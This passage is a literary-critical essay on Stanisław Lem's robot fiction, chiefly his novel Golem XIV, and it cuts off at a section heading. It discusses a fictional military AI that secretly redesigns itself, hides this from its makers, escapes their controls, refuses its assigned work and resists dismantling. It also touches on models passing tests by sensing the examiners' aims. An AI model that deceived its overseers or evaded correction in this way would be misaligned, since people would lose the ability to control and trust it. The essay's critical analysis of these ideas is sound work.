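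Zebrowski describes how widely scholars discuss Asimov's Three Laws. *Moral Machines* (2009), a standard book on ethical AI, has at least eighteen pages on them, and the 2012 anthology *Robot Ethics* mentions them in nine chapters. Many of these writers bring up the laws only to reject them, as she admits she has done herself. She thinks the laws have narrowed the discussion and that Lem's stories would have been a better place to start. Lem was right that the laws make poor engineering, but they have done more as fiction than he allowed, since Asimov's own plots contain most of the objections to them.

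### Competing with beer

Lem's criticism of science fiction extended beyond robots. In *Remarks Occasioned by Dr. Plank's Essay "Quixote's Mills"*, Lem (1973) says that by tradition a literary work is significant to the degree that it differs nontrivially from everything published before. He thought American science fiction writers made little effort to meet this standard. *Stanislaw Lem, Philip K. Dick, and American Science Fiction* (2018), a note in *Science Fiction Studies*, quotes his 1975 description of the genre as "a domain of herd creativity" in which different authors' books are like rounds of the same game.

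Lem was ruder in an article for the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. *Atlas*, an American magazine of translations from the foreign press, ran it in August 1975 as "Looking Down on Science Fiction", and a 2012 blog post, *Ray Bradbury, BACH, and Stanislaw Lem*, reprints that version. In it, Lem says that science fiction claims to be the mythology of a technological civilisation but is mostly bad writing with wooden dialogue, and that most of it is to real scientific or philosophical knowledge as pornography is to love. He had nothing against entertaining nonsense, but he could not understand why fiction about science should be hostile to science.

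His explanation was commercial. The American author Poul Anderson had reminded his colleagues in a professional bulletin that they were competing for their readers' beer money, so they should cut anything that might send a reader to the bar. Lem replied that the silent, endless space that frightened Pascal could never compete with beer, and that only a painted imitation could. He thought no literature worth mentioning would exist if all authors had taken such advice.

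Lem's own figures support a defense of the writers he was attacking. He says that some 500 members of the Science Fiction Writers of America published about 100,000 pages a year, and that publishers still paid two cents a word, as they had in 1946. That is 200 pages per author, or, at about 300 words a page, 60,000 words and $1,200 a year, which was too little to live on. Lem recognized the poverty but said that it did not excuse bad books. He had worked under different pressures himself. Censors had held up his first novel for years, but he could also count on large editions from state publishers in communist countries.

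He may also have enjoyed American science fiction more than he admitted. According to the 2018 note, critics took him at his word, but his novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971) shows a certain fascination with popular American writers. Philip K. Dick was the one he praised openly, but according to Culture.pl's *Philip K. Dick*, Dick wrote to the FBI in September 1974 that Lem was probably a communist committee rather than one man.

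### The break with the American writers

The Science Fiction Writers of America made Lem an honorary member in 1973 as a gesture of international goodwill. Culture.pl reports that in 1976, 70 per cent of those who voted wanted to take the honour back.

Members disagreed about why the association ended Lem's honorary membership. Honorary membership was meant for writers who had not published enough in English to qualify for ordinary membership, and by then American publishers had brought out Lem's books. In an online discussion twenty years later, the author Geoffrey Landis said that the association had merely stopped giving Lem a free membership once he could afford to pay. Farber (1996) replied that this was accurate, but that some members' anger at Lem's opinions had prompted the decision. *The Uncanny Robots of Pilot Pirx* (Oramus, 2016) also attributes his removal mostly to his harsh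 criticism of other people's books. Both accounts can be true, since the rule gave members who already wanted Lem removed an acceptable reason to do it.

Lem declined the association's offer of an ordinary membership, and declined again when a member offered to pay his dues. Ursula K. Le Guin resigned over the affair and later refused one of the association's Nebula awards. *Stanislaw Lem*, an index to the journal *Science Fiction Studies*, lists articles and letters on the dispute in three successive issues. The association's president, Andrew Offutt, subtitled his account "One Bad Decision Leading to Another".

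### Lem's own robots

Lem's position may surprise readers who know only his comic stories. In *Fables for Robots*, published in the same year as *Summa*, and *The Cyberiad* (1965), robots are kings, knights and pirates. The heroes, Trurl and Klapaucius, are robots who work as inventors, and they are vain, jealous and quarrelsome. One of Trurl's machines insists that two and two make seven. When he insults it, it tears itself from its foundations and hunts him through the countryside, so Lem himself wrote a revolt of the machines. Zebrowski cites Lem's translator Michael Kandel, who remarked that Lem's robots are "people too".

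One answer is that these robots stand for people. A Culture.pl article on *Fables for Robots* calls the stories "fables about men" and quotes the poet Stanisław Grochowiak, who saw in them mankind's tyrannies, crimes and superstitions carried on in a paradise of technology. The scholar Jacek Sobota compares the artificial minds in Lem and Philip K. Dick to a mirror that reflects the human species, slightly distorted. On this reading, the stories about Trurl are no more about real robots than Aesop's fables are about real foxes. This also fits Lem's statement that he put the ideas he considered unrealisable into his grotesque fiction.

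Zebrowski takes the comic robots more literally. She argues that human vices are mostly by-products of the way the human mind works, so engineers who succeeded in copying it would copy the vices too. On this view, Trurl's furious calculator is a fairly accurate picture of human-like AI. Lem could have accepted this warning, since he thought nobody needed to build such a machine.

The stories about Pirx, a spaceship pilot, are harder to explain away. They are realistic, and their robots work in mines and on ships. In "The Inquest", manufacturers want to sell androids as crew members, and one android pilot, otherwise a perfect machine, develops pride and tries to prove that it is superior to humans. The story includes two things Lem had ruled out in "Scientific Myths": an artificial person made for commercial reasons and a machine that turns against people out of a human vice. The critic Jerzy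 Jarzębski noticed that any touch of humanity in these robots leads to their destruction. In another Pirx story, a robot falls to its death from a mountain it seems to have climbed to test itself.

Lem may have used these robots to study Pirx, who beats the android by hesitating at the right moment rather than by being cleverer, but Lem did not always follow his own advice to other writers. He followed it more closely in *The Invincible* (1964), in which abandoned machines on an empty planet have evolved over generations into swarms of tiny metal insects. The swarms defeat a heavily armed human expedition without hating it, and perhaps without knowing it is there. He followed his advice again in *Golem XIV*, whose computer has no personality of its own.

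## How a war computer stopped serving its makers

The title page of Lem's mock edition gives the publisher as Indiana University Press and the year as 2047. Irving T. Creve, an invented scientist who works with the machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tells its history in the foreword. Thomas B. Fuller II, an invented retired US Army general, answers him in the introduction and defends the people who built it. They agree on most of the facts but disagree about who wronged whom. The 1981 Polish edition lacks the introduction, so its readers had only Creve's admiring account.

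The machine's name is an acronym for General Operator, Long-range, Ethically Stabilized, Multimodeling. It also comes from a Jewish legend, which Bereś retells. A learned rabbi makes a man of clay, a golem, to do his unpleasant household chores. The golem tires of the monotony and smashes everything within reach, until the rabbi pulls a magic tablet out of its mouth and it turns back into clay. Bereś points out that the name contains Lem's own.

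### An arms race in thought

Creve starts with a real machine, ENIAC, the American computer of the 1940s, which he compares to a primitive nerve ganglion. For decades its successors did narrow military jobs, such as choosing targets and processing satellite observations. Even the twelfth generation outdid people only in speed. But speed matters in missile defence, and it was the humans in the system who delayed the response.

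A freeze on the hydrogen bomb race had also released large sums, and after the Vietnam War the Pentagon did not want to give them all up. In the 1980s General Stewart Eagleton proposed a single machine that would stand above all the other military computers. It would analyse economic, political, military and social data and continually improve America's position in the world long before any war began. Liberals, pacifists and many scientists objected, but Congress passed the necessary laws.

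In 1986 the government set up the United States Intellectronical Board, which answered to the president and had $19 billion to spend in its first year. In the Polish text Creve calls this a modest beginning, but the English translation reverses his meaning with "hardly humble beginnings". The board hired IBM and some invented companies to build the machine, which the press called ULVIC, for "Ultimative Victor".

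The Soviet Union may not have been competing. Soviet scientists said at several international conferences that their country was building no such machines, but the Americans took this for deception. When no reports of Soviet work appeared, the CIA and the Pentagon concluded that the secrecy must be extreme. By that reasoning, nothing the Russians did or didn't do could have stopped the American programme.

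In *Summa*, Lem says people need thinking machines because science is running out of scientists, but in the novel, nine years later, generals want them because they fear that other generals will have them first. That fear makes it harder to stop and check what one has built. Creve says the Pentagon planned to keep replacing its computer strategists with better models and was dissatisfied even with one that had just won its war games.

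### Bred, not built

Engineers constructed every generation of computers until about 2000, when they began to let new machines evolve as patterns of symbols inside existing ones. Creve says the idea was already known, but no computer before the Federal Informatics Network had enough capacity to serve as the environment for this. At night, when few people were using it, the network produced one "synthetic species of Intelligence" after another. Sixty-five generations took barely a decade, and the engineers gave a metal body only to the machines that seemed to deserve one.

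Lem put the idea more simply in a conversation that Bereś quotes. He asked why anyone should build successive generations of real computers when they can be built mathematically inside a big mother computer. After a while, he said, the whole network would become "pregnant" and give birth to a first "proto-Golem".

Creve's figures are a little inflated. Sixty-five generations in ten years is one every eight weeks. The engineers had taken some forty to fifty-five years to get from ENIAC to the twelfth generation, or about four years per generation. The network was therefore twenty to thirty times faster, but Creve describes a thousandfold acceleration. Both figures can be right if each generation stands for dozens of variants that the network tried and dropped.

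In 1964 Lem had objected to his own idea that a technical copy of evolution might take hundreds of thousands of years. The breeding programme takes only a decade, because symbols can multiply much faster than animals. Bereś traces the idea of self-improving computers back to *Summa*, which does contain the ingredients, the black box and the information farm. But the farm breeds theories in the form of molecules, while the network breeds minds made of symbols, and Lem had not combined the black box with the farm in his chapter on thinking machines.

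Creve leaves out the most important detail, how the network chose the survivors. The foreword has no counterpart to the information farm's test of correct prediction. Karolina Owczarek, in *Reason Liberated. "Golem XIV" as an Example of Singularity*, reads the book as showing how an ordinary computer could evolve into a conscious superintelligence. The book shows the stages of that development well enough but does not explain what drove the machines from one stage to the next. If the network rewarded skill at strategy, for instance, it is odd that its best products lost all interest in strategy.

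### Obedience as an instinct

The bred prototypes of the seventy-eighth and seventy-ninth generations had a new fault, indecision, which the engineers called machine neurosis. Creve explains it by comparing insects with people. An insect arrives with its instincts complete and obeys them without thinking, while a person has to learn how to behave and so can also decide to behave differently. Computers up to the twentieth generation were like insects, since they could neither question nor change their programs. The Pentagon needed a machine that could improve itself, so it had to give up the reliability of a fixed program.

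By the eightieth generation, preparing a computer for work was more like bringing up a child than like programming. The engineers wanted to give it fixed values as well as knowledge, while leaving it free to think. Creve lists the national interest, the principles of the US Constitution, various codes of standards and an absolute command to follow the president's decisions. The engineers built these into the machine's structure, in the way that evolution gives people their drives, because it could have thought about rules stored in its memory and rejected them. A man can change his whole outlook on life, Creve says, but he cannot abolish his sexual urge by an act of will.

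Eldon Patch, a professor of psychonics (the novel's science of artificial minds), told a congress that this would not work. He said that such a computer might cross an "axiological threshold" (axiology is the study of values) and then question every principle its makers had given it. If it could not defy a command openly, it would find a roundabout way to resist it.

The engineers' own example supports Patch. People still have the sexual urge, but contraception lets them satisfy it without having the children it evolved to produce, and celibate monks refuse to satisfy it at all. Human drives also last because people without them tend to leave fewer descendants. Nothing similar protected the machines' loyalty. The engineers implanted it in minds that could rebuild themselves, and a mind that rebuilds itself may not copy every part.

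Patch's warning resembles what Lem had written about the economic regulator, which tries a more roundabout method each time its advisers stop it. The regulator still uses these methods to pursue the goal that people gave it, however, whereas Patch feared that the goal itself would disappear.

The board dismissed Patch, partly because it considered his whole profession left-wing, and a campaign to discredit him followed. The public paid more attention to a sociologist named Lickey, whose best seller *Cybernetics—Death Chamber of Civilization* predicted that the strategist would enslave humanity, perhaps in secret alliance with a Russian computer. Lem had rejected this kind of story in *Summa* as a medieval myth retold in technical terms. Here he lets it overshadow Patch's better argument, because officials could treat Patch's paper as one more irrational fear.

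In 2019 an institute in Illinois produced ETHOR BIS, a computer of "unimpeachable morals" that the government had ordered for research on how machines behave. Its values were completely stable, and it resisted every attempt to corrupt it. The results were reassuring, and nobody demonstrated when the first Golem started work at the White House a year later.

ETHOR BIS could not settle the question. Patch had said that a computer might cross a threshold. A machine below it would pass all the tests, whatever happened to its successors, and a machine above it might also pass if it recognized what the examiners wanted. Researchers today have to consider this second possibility, because a model can believe it is being tested without saying so.

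### The strategists resign

For a few years the programme looked like a success. By 2020, according to Creve, Golem VI had more logical elements than the average general. That year it commanded the Atlantic alliance's manoeuvres and defeated an imaginary enemy led by the best graduates of West Point.

The Pentagon's final strategist was to process over 1,900 times as much information as a human being and to have an IQ of 450 to 500 "centiles". A centile is a rank out of a hundred, so the figure makes no sense, and Lem may have intended it as a joke about military specifications. The project spent $119 billion in three years. The army and navy spent another $46 billion on preparations, mostly on housing the strategist under the Rocky Mountains, where armour plate four metres thick imitated the shape of the natural rock.

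In 2023 Golem XII was serving as chief of the general staff during a crisis in Patagonia. It made a routine assessment of the intelligence of a General Oliver and refused to work with him. When the Senate sent a special commission to investigate, the machine insulted three of the commissioners. After several more clashes the authorities took it apart. Golem XIV replaced it, because the factory had already rejected the thirteenth machine as incurably schizophrenic.

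It took almost two years to get the new machine running. The first time it faced the annual planning of nuclear attacks, it told a group of experts that it had no interest in the supremacy of the Pentagon's military doctrine or in America's position in the world. The experts threatened to dismantle it, but it did not change its mind. The English translation calls Golem's statement "complicated", but Lem's Polish word means "concise", which suits the scene better.

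Two other machines also failed. A larger one, nicknamed Honest Annie, stopped answering. SUPERMASTER, which the army had built in secret, told a congressional hearing that geopolitics was nothing compared with ontology, the philosophical study of what exists, and that universal disarmament was the best guarantee of peace. A General Walker tried to attack it. Lem makes the failure general by having different companies build the machines, at least one of them to an entirely new design, which rules out a faulty component within the story. This is not evidence about real machines, because Lem decided how all of the fictional ones would turn out.

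After a leak to the press, somebody at the Pentagon ordered soldiers to dismantle Golem XIV and Honest Annie, but the armed guards would not let the soldiers in. Congress investigated for two years. The attorney general wanted to prosecute the board's executive committee and the designers, but the court decided that nobody had committed sabotage and that the evolution of artificial intelligence had inevitably led to this result. A Professor Hyssen testified that "the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave."

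Hyssen's sentence sounds like an explanation but gives no reason. Very clever people have served stupid masters, sometimes willingly. Lem's argument against Asimov's laws doesn't supply a reason either, because a machine able to drop a value may still want to keep it. Creve shows that Golem abandoned its loyalty but doesn't explain why it wanted to.

Brown treats the story as a failed attempt to instil values and writes that Golem refuses to be aligned, meaning that it won't adopt the aims its makers chose. Palm (2023), in an article comparing Golem's forecasts with theories of the singularity (*GOLEMA XIV prognoza rozwoju ludzkiej cywilizacji a typologia osobliwości technologicznych*), calls the revolt intellectual and contrasts it with the violence of the *Terminator* films. Golem despises the job its makers built it for and wants knowledge instead. Bereś likewise says that the revolt harms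 nobody and that the government loses only some money and a military doctrine. His description is true of the foreword but less so of the book's afterword.

Wojewoda (2025) argues in *Projekt Golem XXV* that the machine's moods and its tendency to rebel can't be explained unless it is conscious. Lem's regulator counts against this, because it gets around its advisers without knowing that it does. To defy its owners, a machine only needs to have different aims and act on them. Golem may well be conscious, but its ability to talk about itself would be better evidence of that than its defiance.

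Creve writes that the United States spent $276 billion on the whole programme and got "a set of luminal philosophers", luminal because they calculated with light. He probably leaves out a good deal of the spending, since fifteen years at the board's first annual budget would come to $285 billion. A group of congressmen close to the president rescued the two surviving machines, and the Pentagon lent them to MIT in perpetuity.

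Scientists and guests could listen to Golem lecture at MIT. Its hosts give different figures for its speed. Creve says that it can put thoughts into words up to 400,000 times faster than a human being, while the printed instructions for visitors say that it thinks more than a million times faster. Both may be correct, since one figure is for wording and the other for thinking. The instructions add that Golem composes an hour's speech in a few seconds, which is only about a thousand times faster than speaking it. But they also say that Golem may devote as little as a thousandth of itself to a session. If speed shrinks in proportion, a thousandth of a machine a million times faster than a person would need 3.6 seconds to compose the speech. Nobody could check this, because Golem had repeatedly rebuilt itself and its hosts knew its structure only imperfectly.

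### Critical mass

General Fuller objects that Creve makes the builders look ignorant. They knew, he says, that a lesser mind cannot assemble a greater one piece by piece, any more than Baron Münchhausen could pull himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Lem had used almost the same image in *Summa*, where his solution was to treat the machine as a black box. Fuller says the builders had to make an embryo, which the network bred and which then developed by its own efforts.

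Fuller says that such an embryo has to reach a certain size, below which no artificial thinker will ever perfect itself. He compares this to uranium. When a nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, most of the neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Above the critical mass, each split causes more than one further split on average, and the reaction grows exponentially.

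A little arithmetic shows how sharp the threshold is. Let k be the average number of new splits that each one causes. A single split then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If each split in a nuclear chain reaction causes an average of k more, a chain that starts with one split never exceeds 10 in total when k is 0.9. When k is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 splits, and the numbers keep growing. For a mind, k would measure how large an improvement each improvement makes possible. A machine with k = 0.9 would gain ten times as much in total as it gained from its first discovery about itself, then stop improving, while a slightly better machine with k = 1.1 would continue. Engineers who had watched many machines stall might therefore have no warning that the next one would keep going.

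Lem had been moving towards this idea for some time. In *Dialogues* he discussed the complexity a system needs to produce others as complex as itself, which corresponds to k = 1. In *Summa* he borrowed Lévi-Strauss's comparison of industrial civilisation to a chain reaction. Fuller applies the comparison to a single mind that produces a better version of itself.

The weak point is the assumption that k stays the same. Physicists can measure k for uranium, where it falls within a fraction of a second as the exploding metal expands. Nobody has measured it for a mind, but it would probably fall there too, because the easy improvements tend to come first. Lem's own figures for science in *Summa* support this, since the number of scientists has to grow eightfold for the number of discoveries to double. If a mind's progress depended on its ability in the same way, it would keep improving with no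 threshold or avalanche, and each doubling of its ability would take about 1.6 times as long as the last.

Fuller says that the theory defined the critical mass by constants and variables for the growth of "trees of heuristics", but that "for obvious reasons" he cannot go into details, implying military secrecy. Lem had another reason to leave them out, since he admitted to Bereś that he had conjured away certain matters in the book that were not clear to him.

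The general also recalls that the scientists at Alamogordo waited in fear for the first atomic test, although they had the best theory available. He says no scientist can be sure he knows everything about what he is studying, least of all when he expects the product to be cleverer than himself. He means this as an excuse for the builders, but it is equally a reason against putting the product in charge of nuclear planning.

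### What Golem kept to itself

Fuller's main charge is that Golem deceived its makers. As it worked, it gradually changed "from object to subject", from a machine built by others into its own builder, without telling anyone. When a special committee of the House and Senate asked about this, Golem replied that it had followed the "fine tradition" of Daedalus, who also declined to tell Minos about certain properties of feathers and wax.

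In the Greek myth, King Minos of Crete holds the craftsman Daedalus prisoner, and Daedalus escapes on wings he made from feathers and wax. Golem's answer therefore admits the concealment and defends it, since it casts the Pentagon as a jailer, and a prisoner doesn't owe his jailer an account of his plans. The comparison leaves out Daedalus's son Icarus, who died when he flew too near the sun and the wax melted, a danger Daedalus knew about.

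Creve's foreword does not mention the matter. According to Fuller, Creve thinks that wanting to make Golem a slave of the Pentagon was far worse than the trick by which it got free. Fuller replies that the builders were only trying to strengthen their country's defences and keep as much control as they could, and would have been "irresponsible madmen" otherwise. He admits that nobody has an ethical arithmetic for deciding which side behaved worse. Fuller's account also casts doubt on Creve's remark that Golem takes no interest in power, because the machine had by then taken control of its own construction.

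Together, the two accounts make Golem's open refusal easier to understand. In Creve's version, Golem risks destruction for its opinions and people rescue it. Fuller says the hidden change eventually let Golem defeat every means of control its builders tried. If it had already got that far when it addressed the experts, their threat to dismantle it may not have meant much, although Golem XII, which also spoke its mind, had been dismantled.

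The regulator in Lem's *Summa* does harm unknowingly and hides nothing. Golem knows exactly what is happening to it and keeps it secret, so its better knowledge makes matters worse.

The regulator was at least required by a rule to announce every change it intended to make. Creve's list of the Golems' values includes obedience to the president but no duty to report changes in themselves. That was an obvious omission by people building a machine to improve itself. But such a duty would have been one more value in the machine's structure, and Patch had warned that a machine past the threshold could question all its values.

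## What Golem teaches, and why it leaves

*Golem XIV* contains two of the lectures that Golem gives at MIT, the inaugural one on humankind and number 43, on Golem itself. Its listeners get printed instructions not to look for a personality in Golem. It ignores illogical remarks or points out the mistake in them, but it does not want to humiliate anyone. The instructions suggest that Golem's behaviour makes most sense if one assumes it cares whether thought agrees with reality.

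In a 1972 letter quoted in Lem.pl's *The Selfish Gene*, Lem told his translator Kandel that he was typing the brashest things anyone could think, and that putting them into a computer's mouth let him write what he "would not dare to say otherwise". He must have meant the inaugural lecture, since the farewell lecture came out only in 1981.

### A letter from nobody to nobody

The inaugural lecture, "About Man Threefold", considers human beings first as they appear in their own history, then as an engineer would judge them, and finally in relation to machines like Golem.

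Golem begins with Robinson Crusoe, who has to make do with whatever he finds on his island. An animal inherits instructions for nearly everything it must do. Humans lost most of these, and Golem defines intelligence as the ability to do by one's own means, and at one's own risk, what animals are instructed to do. People filled the gap with cultures. But a culture works only while its members do not know that they invented it, so they credited their rules to spirits and gods. Once anthropologists had catalogued enough cultures to show that every rule could have been different, the rules lost their authority. In *Summa* Lem had blamed changing technology for the decline of custom, and Golem adds knowledge as another cause.

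The engineer's view starts with heredity. A living thing passes on a code, the instructions for building another like itself. Bodies wear out but the code continues, so Golem concludes that bodies exist for the sake of the code, or in its words, "the meaning of the transmitter is the transmission". A whale, a pine tree or a moth will serve equally well if it passes the code on. Copying is almost perfect, and all species come from its rare errors. If the first cells had copied themselves without a mistake, they would still be the only life on Earth.

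This is the part that Lem accepted as his own, and Lem.pl repeats his claim to have anticipated Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). The claim is too generous, because W. D. Hamilton and George C. Williams had published the main ideas in 1964 and 1966, and Golem itself appeals to what "your molecular biologists are now saying". The theories also differ, since Dawkins's genes compete with rival versions of themselves for a place in the next generation, while Golem describes a single code that has no rivals.

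### The alga and the eagle

Golem's law of evolution is more clearly Lem's own, and it reverses the usual picture. Golem says that organisms are less perfect than the code that builds them, and that they have been getting worse. An alga turns sunlight directly into living matter, while an eagle lives on mice that live on plants, and flies by flapping. Golem asks why life went from handling single particles of light to the bellows, pumps and levers of a medieval workshop, and to animals that die when one artery closes.

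Golem answers that the earliest organisms were so small that their organs were single molecules, which worked only if they were precise to the atom. Larger bodies could work with cruder parts, because selection depends only on whether an organism passes on its code. More parts needed more supervision, which needed still more parts. *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej* (Owczarek, 2019) quotes the critic Małgorzata Szpakowska, who sums up the result by saying that a human being is no better than a cell at keeping itself in balance.

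Golem is right that complexity is not the same as quality, but its favourite example is poor, because an eagle could not live on sunlight. An eagle's wings cover a little over half a square metre. Averaged over day and night, they would catch about 100 watts even in a sunny country. Plants store at most about 5 per cent of the light they receive, so the eagle would get at most about 5 watts, and it needs about 10 just to sit still. A mouse has gathered its energy from much more ground than a wing could cover, so eating mice is a sensible solution, not a decline.

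Golem also changes its standard for judging organisms. If bodies have no task except passing on the code, the eagle does its job as well as the alga. The eagle looks like bungled work only when judged against the cleverest thing any organism has done, which is the comparison Golem proposes.

In Golem's account, the human brain began as an overseer for bodies that were falling into disorder. It served the code without knowing it, grew because it was useful, and eventually invented language, a second code. Golem denies that this was pure luck. It argues that just as one rat in a large enough pack will find its way out of a labyrinth, evolution will pass through every possible state, including intelligence, if it goes on long enough. Similarly, nobody could have predicted Shakespeare from the speech of the early English, but the English language was bound to produce poetry.

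The rats are more convincing than the general principle. A stretch of hereditary code only 100 letters long, in an alphabet of four, has 4^100 possible forms, or about 10^60. That is far more than the number of organisms that have ever lived, so evolution has tried almost none of those forms. Golem's conclusion can still be true if a great many different forms would count as intelligent, but time alone does not guarantee it.

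### The crossroads

Golem predicts that within a century people will learn to rewrite the genetic code that made them and use it to build things that have nothing to do with heredity. At that point, it says, they will need more intelligence than a human brain can hold.

Golem explains the limit by comparing a mind to a traveller on a globe, who can go round forever without meeting an edge although the surface is finite. Only somebody outside the surface can see that it is finite. A mind also circles without noticing, and Golem says it stands far enough above people to see where their thinking turns back on itself.

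The geometry is wrong, and the error matters to the argument. A surveyor can discover that the Earth is round without leaving it. A triangle with one corner at the North Pole and the other two a quarter of the way round the equator from each other has three right angles, which no flat triangle can have. People have also found some limits of their own reasoning from the inside. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that in any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements have no proof.

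Golem states the choice as a fable about a traveller at a crossroads. A signpost warns him that he will lose his head if he turns left, that he will perish if he turns right, and that he cannot go back. Losing one's head means accepting what a higher intelligence produces without understanding it. People would be like children who never grow up and stay in an adult's care. Perishing means rebuilding the mind so thoroughly that nothing of natural humanity remains. Those who stay at the crossroads will stagnate, and will feel imprisoned because they now know their limits.

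Owczarek reads this as a call for genetic change and cognitive improvement. Golem says in the lecture that urging people to do this would be ridiculous, since they will do it anyway, bit by bit. But in lecture 43 it describes the same passage as the help it has given humanity. Lem did not think anyone could seriously recommend the change.

The weakest part is the claim that nobody can remain at their present level of understanding. Many people know they will never follow advanced mathematics and do not feel imprisoned. Golem offers no proofs here, and says its proofs could not be expressed in human language. That may be true, but a listener cannot tell whether Golem is bluffing.

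Golem ends the lecture by reassuring people that there will be no titanic struggle with the machine, though it says they secretly look forward to one. They can smash the machine, and "it will not even defend itself."

### Nobody in particular

Golem gives lecture 43 to a group of European philosophers who want to know how it can call itself Nobody and still say "I". It replies that it is an intelligence rather than an intelligent person, just as water is a different sort of thing from the Amazon or the Baltic. It says "I" because the pronoun came with the language it learned from people.

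The argument for this depends on the order in which things evolved. Animals had a drive to survive, and some individuality, long before they had much intellect. Intellect developed later to serve that drive, but it can separate from it, so an intellect need not belong to anybody. The builders of machines missed this because they kept looking for a person inside. Golem can behave like a person when it has visitors, much as a guest adopts the manners of the house, but a fixed character would limit it to a narrow range of concerns. It claims that "the more Intelligence in a mind, the less person in it," and compares its normal state to that of a man so deep in thought that he forgets himself.

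Wojewoda calls this thinking without a thinking "I", and says that it upsets the common belief that being a person is the highest form of existence. The example of the absorbed thinker does not quite show this, because the man chose his subject out of care for it and will still care when he looks up. Golem, too, always wants to know more, whatever persona it adopts. It says that with no body, no heritage and no feelings, it can only be a philosopher, but such a mind could just as well do nothing. Lem has removed all the usual motives from his machine except curiosity, and he gives little reason why that one should survive.

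Golem's remarks on love raise the same difficulty. It quotes St Paul's First Letter to the Corinthians, in which a man with every gift but love is "as sounding brass, or a tinkling cymbal", and says that Paul was describing Golem. It has no love and does not want any. A body needs water, food and offspring, but its owner doesn't know why, so evolution rewards him with pleasure and threatens him with pain. Love is part of this system, and a mind that sees through the system and has no body to serve can do without love.

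This explains why Golem does not need love, but it is not an argument against love. Human curiosity also evolved, and if that does not make curiosity worthless, it does not make love worthless either. Lem did not share Golem's view. His summary of it on Lem.pl, that human emotions are redundant, is harsher than the lecture, in which Golem calls love "as necessary to you as it is useless to me".

Golem also doesn't describe itself as indifferent, in the sense of having neither good will nor ill will. It says its polite mask hides neither scorn nor "the immobility of complete indifference". Evolution is cruel without being a person, so kindness could also exist without a person behind it. Golem grants people's wishes as long as doing so would not harm them.

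### Balloons, clouds and tunnels

Golem calls the study of the possible levels of mind, and of the ways between them, toposophy, from the Greek words for place and wisdom. Golem puts the human brain at zero on the scale and animal brains below. If someone enlarged a human brain like a balloon, its intelligence test scores would rise until it entered a cloud that Golem calls a "zone of silence". There the brain is too large to work as it did before, but it cannot yet work as the thing it is turning into. If it comes out at the top, it is a different kind of mind, with another zone of silence above it.

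Natural evolution cannot take a species through such a zone, because every generation has to survive and a paralysed one would die out. A mind that rebuilds itself can try, and Golem did so by splitting itself into a part that would be rebuilt and a part that would do the rebuilding. It could not know beforehand whether it would get through, so it left an alarm program to revive it if it got stuck. It got through with "more luck than sense", because it later discovered that the process is partly irreversible and the alarm would have been useless.

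The zones explain what became of the other machines. Golem XIII, which the factory rejected as schizophrenic, started from a different place, bored deeper into the first zone and got stuck there. Honest Annie has passed through a second zone. Golem finds her about as hard to talk to as people find Golem, and it learns no more from what she says than from its own guesses. The Polish playwright Sławomir Mrożek, whom Wojewoda cites, thought the book was about loneliness, and this is one of the passages that support his reading.

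A mind that gets through a zone may still get stuck later, because each zone has several exits and some lead to forms of mind that cannot climb any further. Golem compares these to insects, which have more species than all other animals together but cannot develop beyond a certain point because their ancestors evolved an outer skeleton. On Golem's ladder a mind can stop for good at any rung, whereas in Fuller's introduction a machine that has passed the critical mass keeps growing.

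Higher zones also need more power. Golem says that a mind of the twelfth zone would need an ocean to cool it, and that one of the eighteenth would turn the continents to lava. It says that a human mind uses a few hundred watts and that its own consumption is greater "to the fifth power", which presumably means 100,000 times as much. If every step up multiplied consumption by that much, 200 watts would become 20 million after one step and 2 × 10^17 after three, which is roughly all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The continents would then melt well before the eighteenth zone. The figures are not serious estimates, but the general point that a growing mind would run out of room on a planet is sound.

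### Why should intelligence have levels?

When asked what the barriers are, Golem answers, "I know and don't know." It points out that nature is lumpy at every scale, from atoms to stars, but concedes that this explains nothing.

Golem's best evidence for the zones is that evolution gets stuck. When a better design requires many changes at once, each harmful without the others, no series of small improvements will lead to it. Insects are a good example. But this difficulty is specific to evolution. Lem had written in *Summa* that engineers, unlike a species, can stop and start again, and Golem's method of having one half of itself rebuild the other is ordinary engineering. For the zones to hold back designers too, there must be some further obstacle.

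Golem turns to Gödel for support, saying that step-by-step progress cannot reach some kinds of mind, just as a given set of axioms cannot prove some truths. The comparison supports only part of the claim. A mathematician can take a statement that the axioms do not settle and add it as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves more than the old one but has unprovable truths of its own, so the process never ends. This fits the idea of an ascent without a top, but nothing in it corresponds to falling silent on the way up, because each system adds only one axiom to the last.

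Gödel's result fits Golem's gamble better than it fits the silence. He also showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so a mind that worked like one could not prove itself sound before building on itself. Golem goes further, saying that no theory could tell tunnels from traps in every case. It claims this can be demonstrated precisely but does not demonstrate it. Turing proved in 1936 that, similarly, no single method can determine for every program whether it will ever finish.

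But Turing's proof allows for many easy cases. A programmer can tell at a glance that some programs will finish, and a cautious mind could make only changes whose results it could check. It would climb more slowly and might miss the best routes, but it could do so without risking its existence at every step. A mind made of ordinary software could also save a copy before changing itself. Golem cannot, because its thinking depends on quantum processes that it cannot run backwards, so the wager may depend more on the hardware Lem gave it than on the nature of minds in general.

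Golem's most frequent comparison is the gap between apes and people. Chimpanzees that have learned sign language understand a man as a keeper, a runner or a juggler, but no one could explain to them what a priest or a mathematician does. Golem adds that the gap between ordinary people and geniuses is tiny by comparison. A genius is like a card player dealt a full suit. His genes are the usual ones in an unusual combination, which his children will not inherit.

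Golem also says that people with brains as good as Newton's must have lived among Stone Age hunters, where their gift was of no use. This weakens the comparison with the apes. If the same brain produces physics in one century but not in another, much of the distance between people and chimpanzees comes from what people have accumulated rather than from a higher level of intelligence.

Speed alone might also account for much of the distance between people and Golem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a superintelligence that works like a human mind but faster, one that combines many lesser minds, and one that is better in quality. Owczarek places Golem, with some reservation, in the last group. But Golem also thinks more than a million times faster than a person. At that speed, a minute of its thought corresponds to nearly two years of human thought, and an hour to more than a century.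 Nobody could follow an argument that takes a century to read, even if each step were simple, so a difference in speed could cut people off from Golem as completely as a difference in kind.

None of this refutes the ladder, which Lem offered only as a guess. The lecture shows that the usual picture of smooth growth is also an assumption, and that a mind that improves itself may lose something by doing so.

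### Why Golem will not save the world

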